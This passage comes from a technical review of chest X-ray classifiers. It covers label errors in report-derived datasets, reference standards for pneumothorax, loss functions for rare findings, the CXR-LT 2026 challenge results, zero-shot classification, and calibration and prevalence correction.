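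When most mentions of a finding are negative, even a small error rate can make many of the positive labels false. Among the 687 Boston reports, a radiologist found 226 that mentioned pneumothorax, of which 179 were negative, 8 uncertain and 39 positive. The CheXpert software recognised 91% of the negative mentions and missed about 16. If it labelled all 16 as positive and labelled the 39 positive mentions correctly, 29% of its positive labels would be false.

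Checks against the images give lower figures. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) looked at 50 ChestX-ray14 images for each label. He used a lenient rule, which counted a label as right if the image could plausibly show the finding, and a stricter one closer to clinical practice. The table compares the resulting precision with the figures from Wang and colleagues' earlier check against reports from Indiana.

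| Label | Against reports | Against images, lenient | Against images, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Fibrosis | not tested | 46% | 26% |
| Emphysema | not tested | 14% | 10% |

The pneumothorax label had good precision overall, but only 60% among patients without a chest drain. That figure is very uncertain because there were few such patients, perhaps ten of the 50. Oakden-Rayner looked only at images that already had the label, so his results don't show how many pneumothoraces it misses.

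Rafferty and Rajan's audit of the other two American datasets was less favourable. Two radiologists each judged 20 images per label in each dataset. They agreed with the pneumothorax label in 30% and 40% of the MIMIC-CXR images, and in 20% and 40% of the CheXpert images. When either radiologist rejected a label of any kind, the original report supported the radiologist in 61 of 71 MIMIC-CXR cases and 64 of 70 CheXpert cases, which points to errors by the labelling software.

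The software did so well on the Boston reports that most pneumothorax labels are unlikely to be wrong for that reason alone. The few cases where the report supported the label were mainly pneumothorax and pneumonia. The radiologists also disagreed on about a fifth of all images, often because one could not see the finding. Some of the rejected pneumothoraces were probably real but too faint to recognise. The audit is a good reason to distrust these labels, but twenty images per dataset are too few to estimate the error rate.

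Better software can fix only some of these errors. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared a radiologist's labels for 500 CheXpert reports with the majority vote of five radiologists who saw only the images. Average agreement over eight labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted uncertain labels. They left out pneumothorax because it was too rare in the sample.

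Part of this disagreement arose because the radiologist who labelled the reports was instructed to leave a general finding blank if a more specific one was present, while the panel marked both. Other causes would affect any labels taken from reports. In 65 studies the report label was positive for pleural effusion but the panel saw none, partly because the reporting radiologist had earlier X-rays and could describe a trace of fluid that remained. In 101 studies the panel saw an enlarged heart that the report label lacked, perhaps because doctors in intensive care rarely need to read about it every day.

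Jain, Smit and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model, to predict from a report what an image classifier had found on the X-ray. Its average F1 against the panel was 0.14 higher than the CheXpert software's, and it agreed with the panel better than the radiologist's labels from the reports did. A model trained this way can learn, for example, which findings tend to accompany an enlarged heart and infer one that nobody mentioned, so its labels are partly guesses from the rest of the report. Newer language models should handle negation and hedging better than hand-written rules do, but they cannot recover an isolated pneumothorax that the reporting radiologist never mentioned.

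### Random and systematic errors

An error is random, in the sense used here, if it is unrelated to how the image looks. Suppose software gives a false pneumothorax label to a share a of images without one and misses a share b of those with one. For an image with a true probability p of pneumothorax, the average label is

(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

A network trained on many such labels with the ordinary loss learns to predict this value instead of p. With a = 1% and b = 20%, an image with a true probability of 90% would get a score of about 0.72. The score still rises with p, so the network can rank images correctly if it has enough examples. But a threshold chosen by treating the scores as true probabilities would be wrong.

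Random label errors in a test set make a good classifier look worse than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays with 20 pneumothoraces, the same error rates leave 16 correct positive labels and add about 10 false ones. If the classifier's true AUROC is 0.95, the 10 mislabelled images will outrank other images without a pneumothorax only about half the time. The measured AUROC is then roughly (16 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.5) / 26 = 0.78. The effect is largest for rare findings because a few false labels can make up a large share of the positives.

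Systematic errors depend on what the image shows, and more data do not remove them. Most of the "emphysema" images that Oakden-Rayner checked showed air under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema), which is a different condition from emphysema of the lung. A network trained on these labels will learn to look for air under the skin, and it will score well if the test labels contain the same mistake. Oakden-Rayner warns that such a model can fail without anyone noticing.

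An AUROC measured against report-derived labels, such as CheXNet's for pneumothorax, can be too low or too high. The pneumonia labels can be checked directly on the images that radiologists read for the CheXNet study. Oakden-Rayner notes that the original ChestX-ray14 labels had an F1 of 0.288 on those images, lower than any of the radiologists'.

### What counts as the truth

The choice of reference standard can change a classifier's measured sensitivity even if its flags stay the same. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients whose CT scans show a pneumothorax, the original X-ray reports mention 50 of the cases, and a panel of radiologists finds those 50 and 15 more. Software flags 60: 45 that were in the reports, 12 that only the panel added, and 3 visible only on CT. Its sensitivity is therefore 90% measured against the reports (45 of 50), 88% against the panel (57 of 65), and 60% against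 CT (60 of 100).

| Reference standard | Cases counted | Flagged | Measured sensitivity | Correct flags counted as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 50 | 45 | 90% | 15 |
| Panel | 65 | 57 | 88% | 3 |
| CT | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 |

Measured against the reports, the software looks very sensitive, but the 15 cases it found and the radiologists missed count as false positives. Software that flagged exactly the 50 reported cases would get a perfect score despite finding fewer pneumothoraces. A test set labelled only from reports can't show whether software catches pneumothoraces that radiologists overlook, which is one of the main reasons to use it, or which ones both miss.

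A panel of radiologists corrects individual mistakes. For *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019), two radiologists with more than 15 years' experience re-read 565 images from a cancer-screening trial, and the researchers counted the original label as a third opinion. But panel members can make the same mistakes as each other, and they often work without the patient's history or earlier X-rays. They also disagree. In Dong and colleagues' study, two radiologists checked 159 NIH images for six rare findings and reached different conclusions on 53, so a third radiologist decided those cases.

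CT is the better standard for estimating how many patients with a pneumothorax the whole process will miss. A panel's reading of the X-ray is a fairer standard for judging whether software finds what is visible there. CT labels are biased because doctors scan only some patients, often those with injuries or puzzling symptoms. The pneumothorax may also grow or shrink between the X-ray and the scan. The most informative test would use CT to determine who has a pneumothorax and also record which cases a panel could see on the X-ray.

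Researchers can improve test labels without starting from scratch, as they did for PadChest-GR, a subset of PadChest that Dong and colleagues used to test entries in the CXR-LT 2026 competition. Nine senior and five junior radiologists reviewed the data. Two of them independently checked each study, with access to the image, the report, the list of findings taken from the report and any available earlier image. If they could not agree, three senior radiologists reviewed the case, and at least two had to approve it. Two radiologists then reviewed every sentence that described a finding and drew a box around the finding if it had a clear location.

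This process should remove many errors of negation and wording, and the boxes let researchers check whether a classifier responded to the right part of the chest. But the list of findings came from the original reports, so the reviewers could more easily reject a false pneumothorax than notice one that the first radiologist had missed.

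## Learning findings that have few examples

Even correct labels help little if only a few images have them. Chest X-rays have a long tail of findings that each appear in a small share of images, and some of these are emergencies. Developers try to compensate by changing the loss function, repeating the rare images or generating artificial ones. Since 2023, a series of public competitions called CXR-LT (for "long-tailed") has tested many of these methods.

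### How negatives dominate training

Suppose a finding appears in one image in 1,000, so a training set of 100,000 images has 100 positives and 99,900 negatives. The slope of the ordinary loss, p − y, determines how hard each image pushes the finding's z up or down. If every score starts at 0.5, the positives push z up with a total of 50 and the negatives push it down with a total of 49,950, which is 999 times as much.

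The quickest way to reduce the loss is to lower the constant in the final layer, which lowers the score of every image. Once all scores reach 0.001, the upward and downward pushes on them balance at 99.9 each. The average loss has then dropped by 99%, from 0.69 to 0.008, but the network still gives every image the same score because it has learned how common the finding is and not what it looks like.

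To improve further, the network has to learn a pattern that separates the 100 positives from the rest. Networks train on small batches of images, and with 32 images per batch, about 97% of batches contain no positive. All findings also share every layer except the final one, so common findings largely determine which visual features the network learns.

### Changing the loss

Class-weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss of each positive by a weight w_c:

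L = −Σ [ w_c y_c log p_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c) ]

If one training image in 1,000 shows a finding, giving positive images a weight of 999 would give the positive and negative images equal total influence on the model at the start of training. It would also make one false positive label count as much as 999 correct negative labels, which is risky when the labels are derived from reports. The weight would also inflate the model's scores, so an image with a true probability of 0.1% would get a score of 0.5.

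Focal loss reduces the loss on images that the network already scores correctly. If p is the predicted probability of a finding, an image with the finding contributes −(1 − p)^γ log p and an image without it contributes −p^γ log(1 − p). A larger γ reduces the loss on easy images more. Asymmetric loss uses separate exponents, γ₊ for positives and γ₋ for negatives. *Projection-Aware Multi-Label and Zero-Shot Chest X-Ray Classification* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets γ₋ higher than γ₊ so that easy negatives lose most of their influence on training.

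The table shows how much each group of images adds to the total loss at a hypothetical point in training. The network still misses all 100 positives, scoring them 0.05. It gives an uncertain score of 0.5 to 1,000 negatives, perhaps because they show skin folds. The other 98,900 negatives score 0.01.

| Loss | Positives | Hard negatives | Easy negatives | Positives' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 300 | 693 | 994 | 15% |
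| Class-weighted, w = 999 | 299,272 | 693 | 994 | 99% |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 270 | 173 | 0.1 | 61% |
| Asymmetric, γ₊ = 0, γ₋ = 4 | 300 | 43 | below 0.1 | 87% |

Weighting positive examples more heavily makes them account for almost all of the training loss. Focal loss removes most of the contribution from easy negatives but keeps much of the contribution from hard ones, such as skin folds that look like a pneumothorax. Asymmetric loss reduces the contribution from these hard negatives further.

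Label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM) makes the task harder for rare findings during training. It subtracts a margin from the z of the correct answer before computing the loss, so the network must reach a higher z to get the same credit. The margin is

Δ_c = K / n_c^(1/4)

where n_c is the number of examples and K a constant. A finding with 100 examples gets a margin about 3.2 times as large as one with 10,000. The idea is that a few examples cover little of a finding's variety, so the network should leave more room around them. Developers often combine LDAM with deferred re-weighting, in which training starts with equal weights and switches to weights that favour rare findings once the network has learned general features.

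Sulake (2026), in *Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, adapted LDAM to sigmoid outputs and changed the loss weights after 60% of training (deferred re-weighting). With ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, this raised the mean average precision over 30 findings from 0.325 with ordinary cross-entropy to 0.424. Sulake concludes that the method should be the default for such tasks. However, ResNet-50 was the only one of the seven network designs also tested with ordinary cross-entropy, and its F1 at the reported threshold was lower with the new method (0.268) than with cross-entropy (0.322).

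Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *TRCGL-Net*, using images from the same source. Adding LDAM to a ConvNeXt lowered its mean average precision from 0.332 to 0.296, and from 0.128 to 0.033 on the six rarest findings, while the F1 rose. The two studies used different networks, image sizes and test images, and neither gives confidence intervals, so it is unclear when LDAM helps.

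Sulake's mean average precision of 0.067 with asymmetric loss is close to chance. He attributes this to the default exponents suppressing the signal from positives, but with γ₊ = 0 the formula leaves the positives' loss unchanged and reduces only the negatives' loss. A failed training run seems more likely, especially since several high-placed CXR-LT teams used this loss successfully.

The winners of the 2026 challenge used what they call a distribution-balanced loss. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-Ray Classification*, subtract a margin from the z of positives only and multiply each finding's whole loss by a weight proportional to

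[ (1 − β) / (1 − β^n_c) ]^α, with β = 0.9999

This weight is based on the "effective number" of examples, which assumes that each further image of a common finding adds less new information. With α = 1, a finding with 100 examples gets about 100 times the weight of one with 50,000, although it has 500 times fewer examples. The weight applies to positives and negatives alike, so it increases the rare finding's influence on the shared layers compared with other findings but does not change the 1 to 999 ratio of positives to negatives within a finding.

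### Repeating and generating images

Developers can also leave the loss alone and show the rare images more often. Pham and colleagues did both. For a finding with frequency f_c, their repeat factor is

r_c = max(1, √(T / f_c))

where T is a chosen threshold frequency. If T is 1%, images of a finding with a frequency of 0.1% appear about 3.2 times as often as before. An image with several findings takes the factor of its rarest one, up to a cap.

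Repeating an image to show a rare finding more often also repeats the image's other labels. Suppose 80 of 100 images with a rare finding also show a chest drain. Showing each of the 100 images ten times adds 720 views of a drain alongside the rare finding, so the network may learn to rely on the drain. Repetition also adds no new patients, and the network may memorise the 100 images it has. The square root and the cap limit both problems but weaken the correction.

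Synthetic images might add variety to the training data. Shao and colleagues generated X-rays for findings with fewer than 500 training examples. They used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image that matches a text description. Adding the generated X-rays raised the mean average precision from 0.367 to 0.436. Two further changes to the network raised it only to 0.441, so most of the gain came from the images.

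The absolute scores may be too high because the network that Shao and colleagues started from had probably been trained on some of their validation images. They link to the 2026 winners' released network as the source of their starting weights, and the winners had trained it on PadChest. This overlap would affect the results both with and without synthetic images, so it does not by itself explain the gain from adding them.

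A model that generates X-rays of rare findings has few examples to learn from, just as the classifier does. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *X-ray Insights Unleashed*, avoided this problem by training their generator on about 321,000 normal X-rays. They took images with both common and rare findings, located the common ones with heat maps and painted normal lung over them, leaving the rare finding in place. Painting over one finding can erase another that overlaps it, so they used GPT-4 to judge which findings were likely to overlap and left those alone. With ResNet-50 on MIMIC-CXR, the mean F1 rose from 0.317 to 0.356, but the F1 for pneumothorax, which was not one of the rare findings they targeted, fell from 0.448 to 0.397. With another network, EfficientNet-B0, the pneumothorax F1 rose from 0.451 to 0.470.

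### CXR-LT in 2023 and 2024

The first two CXR-LT challenges used MIMIC-CXR. In 2023, 59 teams competed on 26 labels, and the four best reached a mean average precision of 0.349 to 0.372. This score gives each finding equal weight, however rare it is. The second challenge added 19 labels, and the best score dropped to 0.281 (Lin, Holste and colleagues, *CXR-LT 2024*, 2025). On the original 26 labels, the leading teams scored 0.370 to 0.373, about the same as the previous winner's score, so the new findings caused the drop.

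The 2024 winner averaged 0.567 on findings present in more than 10% of training images, 0.263 on those in 1% to 10%, and 0.136 on those in less than 1%. It generated 100 synthetic images for each rare finding. The third-placed team used a weighted asymmetric loss instead and also scored 0.136 on the rarest group. These results do not show that either method works better, especially since the teams also used different networks.

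The winner's average precision was 0.608 for pneumothorax, 0.299 for pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen, often from a perforated bowel) and 0.179 for hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together in the pleural space). Label errors probably affected these scores. When Lin and colleagues compared the rule-based labels with 406 reports that people had read, the pneumothorax label had a precision of only 56%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o.

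### The 2026 challenge

For the third challenge, Dong and colleagues switched to PadChest. Teams trained on 142,928 images with report-derived labels for 30 known findings. The test set consisted of 1,400 frontal images from PadChest-GR, with the radiologist-reviewed labels described earlier. A second task covered six findings for which the teams had no labelled examples. Of 72 registered teams, 21 submitted final predictions, and six described their methods for the 30 known findings. Their results were:

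| Place | Mean average precision (95% interval) | AUROC | F1 | Precision | Recall | Published "ECE" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 (0.540–0.621) | 0.926 | 0.352 | 0.590 | 0.296 | 0.920 |
| 2 | 0.483 (0.473–0.543) | 0.919 | 0.316 | 0.531 | 0.267 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.460 (0.437–0.532) | 0.883 | 0.450 | 0.439 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| 4 | 0.430 (0.396–0.487) | 0.875 | 0.248 | 0.450 | 0.207 | 0.916 |
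| 5 | 0.395 (0.373–0.458) | 0.859 | 0.095 | 0.368 | 0.061 | 0.612 |
| 6 | 0.236 (0.231–0.276) | 0.776 | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.520 | 0.726 |

Pham and colleagues came first, Cho and colleagues second and Sulake fifth. The winners fine-tuned a ConvNeXt already trained on MIMIC-CXR, using their distribution-balanced loss and oversampling, and averaged the scores of two versions. They report no results with any of these parts removed, so how much each contributed is unknown. In *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) suggest that training on images and text together explains the team's success in both tasks, but the winners' paper describes such a model only for the six unseen findings.

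The ranking leaves out some capable teams. The three teams behind the winners in the development phase scored between 0.530 and 0.535 there, but in the final test all three scored about 0.058 with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Because the test images came from the same hospital, the drop looks more like a mistake in the submitted files than a failure to learn. Sulake's drop from 0.52 in development to 0.395 is easier to believe, and he attributes it partly to overfitting.

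### Why the third-placed team had the best F1

The third-placed team ranked images less well than the winners but had a much higher F1, 0.450 against 0.352. Unlike average precision and AUROC, F1 depends on a threshold, and the organisers used 0.5 for every finding and every team. If a network gives two true cases scores of 0.45 and 0.40 and everything else less than 0.1, its average precision is 1, but its F1 at that threshold is zero.

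The winners' scores were often too low for this threshold. On average, the winners found 30% of true cases with a precision of 59%, while the third-placed team found 51% with a precision of 44%. One likely cause is that the winners multiplied the network's output score for each abnormality by √(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the score for "normal". If p₀ is 0.5, a score of 0.60 for pneumothorax becomes 0.42 and no longer counts as a detection.

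The third-placed team used asymmetric loss, which tends to raise scores because it gives less weight to negative examples. The loss cannot fully explain the team's result, since the fourth-placed team also used it and found only 21% of true cases. A hospital that set its own threshold for each finding could lower the winners' threshold and probably benefit from their better ranking of cases.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The last column of the table probably gives 1 minus this error rather than the error itself, as Dong and colleagues do in a chart of the same results. The errors would then be about 0.08 for the first, second and fourth teams, 0.20 for the third, 0.39 for the fifth and 0.27 for the sixth. If the winners' error were 0.920, their network would have to give scores near 1 to almost every absent finding,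 and at a threshold of 0.5 it would then detect nearly all true cases instead of 30%. Cho and colleagues measured an error of 0.0045 on their own frontal validation images, which also makes a true value of 0.918 implausible.

### Scores for rare findings

Dong and colleagues also grouped the findings by frequency. The table gives the mean average precision in each group.

| Place | Normal | Common (over 10%) | Medium (1–10%) | Rare (0.1–1%) | Very rare (under 0.1%) |
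|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.826 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.489 | 0.455 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.852 | 0.690 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.796 | 0.661 | 0.384 | 0.368 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 0.780 | 0.568 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.038 |

Scores generally fall as findings become rarer, except that the winners did better on the very rare findings than on the common ones. The averages for the very rare group match those of six findings: pneumothorax, hydropneumothorax, pneumoperitoneum, emphysema, air under the skin and azygos lobe (a harmless variation in the shape of the lung). On the other 24 labels, the first two teams were almost level, at 0.525 and 0.521. Nearly all of the winners' lead therefore comes from the five of these six findings that involve misplaced or excess air.

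The three most relevant to urgent flags had these average precisions:

| Place | Pneumothorax | Hydropneumothorax | Pneumoperitoneum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.608 | 1.000 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.013 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.437 | 0.003 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.689 | 0.167 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.009 | 0.518 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Such large differences suggest that very few test images showed these findings. The hydropneumothorax scores match what a single positive image would produce. Average precision would then be 1 divided by the image's rank, so 1.000 would mean first place, 0.167 sixth and 0.013 about 77th. The scores for the other air findings are consistent with two or three positive images each. The winners' advantage may therefore depend on about ten images, and a perfect score for hydropneumothorax is almost no evidence that the network would detect another case.

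The two best pneumothorax scores came from networks pretrained on other hospitals' X-rays. The winning team started with MIMIC-CXR and the fourth-placed team with Ark+. Pretraining on a dataset in which the finding is more common may help more than adjusting the loss. The evidence is weak, because the sixth-placed team also started with weights from CheXpert, and its DenseNet-121 scored 0.013.

All six teams' models did worse when Dong and colleagues enlarged or shrank each test image by 10%, shifted it by 10% in each direction, and added random noise to about half of the images. The winning team's mean average precision fell from 0.585 to 0.529 and its recall from 0.296 to 0.194. The other teams' mean average precision fell by 0.03 to 0.09. The changes in size and position are no larger than those caused by ordinary differences in how patients stand, but the noise may have been stronger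 than a modern X-ray machine would produce.

The organisers selected test images that had at least one of the target labels, including "normal", and left out side views, so the test set is not a sample of a clinic's patients. It excludes any X-ray whose only abnormality was not among the labels. Because average precision depends on prevalence, a hospital with a different mix of patients would get different values. The training and test images for the 30 findings also came from the same Spanish hospital.

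### Findings without labelled examples

Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that radiology has more than 4,500 distinct findings, so no list of 30 can be complete. In zero-shot classification, a model scores a finding without having had labelled examples of it, usually by comparing the image with a written description.

The 2026 winners used WhyXrayCLIP, an image-text model that others had trained contrastively on MIMIC-CXR. It compares the image with several descriptions of each finding, and the score is

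p_c = sigmoid(α × average similarity between the image and the descriptions of c)

with α set to about 5. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned a similar model, CheXzero, with a mixture of contrastive and asymmetric loss and used descriptions written by a language model, such as "diffuse decreased bone density" for osteopenia. Since they had no labels for the six target findings, they hid six of the 30 known ones during training and tested the model on those. They repeated this with three different groups. The added asymmetric loss raised the mean average precision on the hidden findings from 0.322 to 0.339.

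In the 2026 challenge, the winners scored 0.432, Cho and colleagues 0.311 and the third-placed team 0.224. Entries at chance level scored 0.169. The best score in 2024 was 0.129, but the two years are not comparable because a high average precision was much easier to reach in 2026. All 384 test images that year showed at least one of the unseen findings, whereas the 2024 test used 78,946 images that the organisers had not selected for those findings.

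| Unseen finding | Share of test images | Winners' average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis (curved spine) | 71% | 0.878 |
| Bulla (large air pocket in the lung) | 9% | 0.640 |
| Goiter (enlarged thyroid) | 9% | 0.617 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 7% | 0.305 |
| Osteopenia (low bone density) | 4% | 0.127 |
| Infarction (tissue death from lost blood supply) | 1% | 0.023 |

The shares in the middle column are roughly the chance-level scores, so the winners' results for bulla and goiter are more impressive than their result for scoliosis. The findings were "unseen" only in the sense that nobody had given WhyXrayCLIP labels for them. The 2024 organisers had extracted labels for all six findings except goiter from MIMIC-CXR reports, so the model had probably learned from reports that named those five.

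The winners scored higher on the 79 test images from the NIH (0.514) than on the 305 from PadChest (0.436). Dong and colleagues caution against concluding that the model works better at a new hospital. The NIH images had a more even mix of findings, and the radiologists kept only images in which they could confirm a finding, which probably removed many faint cases. Across both sources, the winning model found only 10% of the unseen findings at a threshold of 0.5.

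## Calibration and the choice of a flagging threshold

Before a classifier's scores can change the order of the reading queue, the hospital must set a threshold for flagging images. This choice is easier if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. For example, one in ten of the images it scores at 10% has the finding. A classifier can rank images well without being calibrated. Halving all of a calibrated classifier's scores would make it understate every risk but would not change its AUROC or average precision.

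### Calibration error and the Brier score

To check calibration, researchers sort images into bins by score, for example 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. They then compare the mean score in each bin with the share of its images that have the finding. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights the gap in each bin b by its number of images, n_b, out of N in total:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share with the finding in b − mean score in b|

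The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between each image's score p_i and its label y_i:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Lower values are better for both. The Brier score also depends on how well the classifier separates images with the finding from those without it, since it reaches zero only if the classifier gives every image with the finding a score of 1 and every other image a score of 0.

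Both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score make a classifier look better than it is when the finding is rare. Suppose 1% of images show a pneumothorax and a model gives every image a score of 0. All the images fall into one bin with a gap of 0.01, so the ECE is 0.01. One image in 100 contributes a squared error of 1, so the Brier score is also 0.01. A model that gives every image a score of 0.01 also ignores the image, but its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.0099.

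ECE can also be low when a classifier's scores are badly wrong for the images that a hospital would flag. For example, a classifier might score 9,900 X-rays at 0.5%, of which 50 have a pneumothorax, and another 100 at 90%, of which only 50 have one. The 90% scores are far too high, but they apply to only 1% of the images, so the ECE is just 0.004. *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also reports the largest gap in any bin, which would be 0.40 here. However, a bin with few images can have a large gap by chance.

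*MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) shows that a classifier can have a low ECE and Brier score yet predict little better than prevalence alone. Its DenseNet-121 had an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.0453, averaged over the 14 ChestX-ray14 findings. Always predicting each finding's prevalence would give a Brier score of 0.0472. At a threshold of 0.5, the network never flagged 11 of the 14 findings and flagged only 1.2% of the pneumothoraces. Its average precision for pneumothorax was still 2.8 times the chance level, so it had learned something. This classifier was unusually weak, trained on 7,200 images of 64 × 64 pixels, but any classifier is worth comparing with a constant prediction.

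### What published studies measure

Mosquera and colleagues surveyed 68 papers on chest X-ray classification from 2019 and 2020, excluding work on COVID-19. AUROC was the main result in 57 of them and accuracy in eight. In 54 papers, the less common class made up under a third of the test images. Thirty of these 54 reported only measures that the common class dominates, and just nine considered calibration at all.

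The team then trained DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert with an unweighted loss. They used one frontal image per patient, removed CheXpert images labelled as showing devices, and repeated the training on five random splits per dataset. On ChestX-ray14, edema (fluid in the lung tissue) had an AUROC of 0.91 but an area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision, of only 0.05. Pleural effusion had an AUROC of 0.89 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.39. A hospital that flagged edema with this network would get mostly false alarms, even though the AUROC was higher for edema than for effusion.

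Part of that difference reflects how rare edema is, because the chance level on this measure equals the prevalence. An area of 0.05 can still be several times the chance level. The journal version, *Class imbalance on medical image classification* (Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues, 2024), adds an adjusted precision-recall area to the recommended measures.

For calibration, Mosquera and colleagues recommend the balanced Brier score, which averages the squared errors separately over images with and without the finding, then adds the two averages. In their experiments, the ordinary Brier score was similar across findings, but the part for positive images was much worse for rare findings. The table compares three models that ignore the image, at a prevalence of 1%.

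| Score given to every image | Brier score | Positives only | Negatives only | Balanced Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.980 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The balanced score penalizes a model that always outputs zero, but it also ranks a model that overstates the average risk fifty-fold above one that gets it exactly right. It can help detect when a classifier neglects rare cases, but it doesn't reliably show whether a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of 10%.

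### How weighted losses inflate scores

Class-weighted losses, which multiply the loss of each positive by a weight w, inflate the scores. To see by how much, take a group of similar images with a true probability p of showing the finding. If the network gives them all the score q, their average loss is

−w p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to q is zero, which happens when wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q). Rearranging gives

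q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p)

If the loss weights positive images by w, the network that minimises it produces scores whose odds are w times the true odds. At 1% prevalence, a weight of 99 gives positives and negatives equal influence. An image with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which the weight raises to 11 to 1, a score of about 92%. An image with a true risk of 1% gets a score of 50%.

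Anyone who knows the weight can reverse the effect:

p = q / [q + w(1 − q)]

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derived an equivalent formula and tested it on CheXNet's pneumonia task. They trained networks on ChestX-ray14 with weights equivalent to 1, 9 and 99, and compared the scores with the observed share of pneumonia labels. Only the unweighted scores matched. The weighted scores lay close to the curves the formula predicts, and the correction brought them into agreement with the observed shares. The evidence consists of graphs for one finding, and the labels came from radiology reports.

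The formula assumes that training reaches the lowest loss. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, tested this on data about which bank products customers buy. The predicted shift in odds explained 98% of the ranking accuracy that a neural network lost through weighting, but only 23% of what a model built from decision trees lost. The formula also does not undo the effect of focal loss, which distorts the odds by a factor that varies with p.

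The distortion can be large in chest X-ray networks. In *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, Seelaboyina and Khan (2026) trained DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14 with either a class-weighted focal loss or plain cross-entropy. The ECE, averaged over the 14 findings, was 0.390 with the focal loss and 0.014 with cross-entropy. The AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.808 and 0.805, so comparing AUROCs alone would have missed the problem. The two training recipes also differed in other ways, but Seelaboyina and Khan attribute the calibration error to the weighted loss, and an error of this size is expected from the formula.

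Repeating rare images has a similar effect because it raises the prevalence in the network's training data. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) describes simulations of clinical risk models that do not use images. In one set, repeating positive cases or discarding negative ones made logistic regression strongly overestimate the risk of rare outcomes. In another set, reported by Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025) in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*, several kinds of model were at least as well calibrated without such corrections as with them.

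Despite these results, weighting may still be useful for X-rays. Seelaboyina and Khan's weighted DenseNet-121 had a slightly larger area under the precision-recall curve than the unweighted one (0.284 against 0.260). A developer can keep that gain and correct the scores afterwards.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

A classifier that is calibrated at one hospital will usually be miscalibrated at another where the finding is more or less common. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image shows a pneumothorax are the odds before anyone looks at it, which depend on the prevalence π, times a likelihood ratio. This ratio measures how much more often such an image occurs among patients with a pneumothorax than among those without. If it is the same at both hospitals, only the first factor changes:

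new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Suppose a classifier trained on data where 5% of images show the finding gives an image a score of 30%. At a hospital where the prevalence is 0.5%, the corrected score is about 4%. The hospital needs an estimate of its own prevalence to make this correction, but it doesn't need labelled images.

The correction depends on the assumption that patients with the condition look alike across sites, as do patients without it, so that only the proportions differ. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which uses the same method to predict antibiotic resistance, states this assumption explicitly. For pneumothorax, it fails if the new hospital sees smaller ones, takes more X-rays of patients lying down, or has fewer patients with chest drains.

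Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a related correction on 30 medical image tasks. They calibrated networks on development data, then varied the mix of test images so that the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error grew with the change in prevalence. The correction kept it close to zero, even with slightly wrong prevalence estimates, and cut the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. But they created each change by resampling images from the same source, so the assumption held by design. The ratio of images without pneumothorax to images with it in an ordinary clinic is also well above ten to one.

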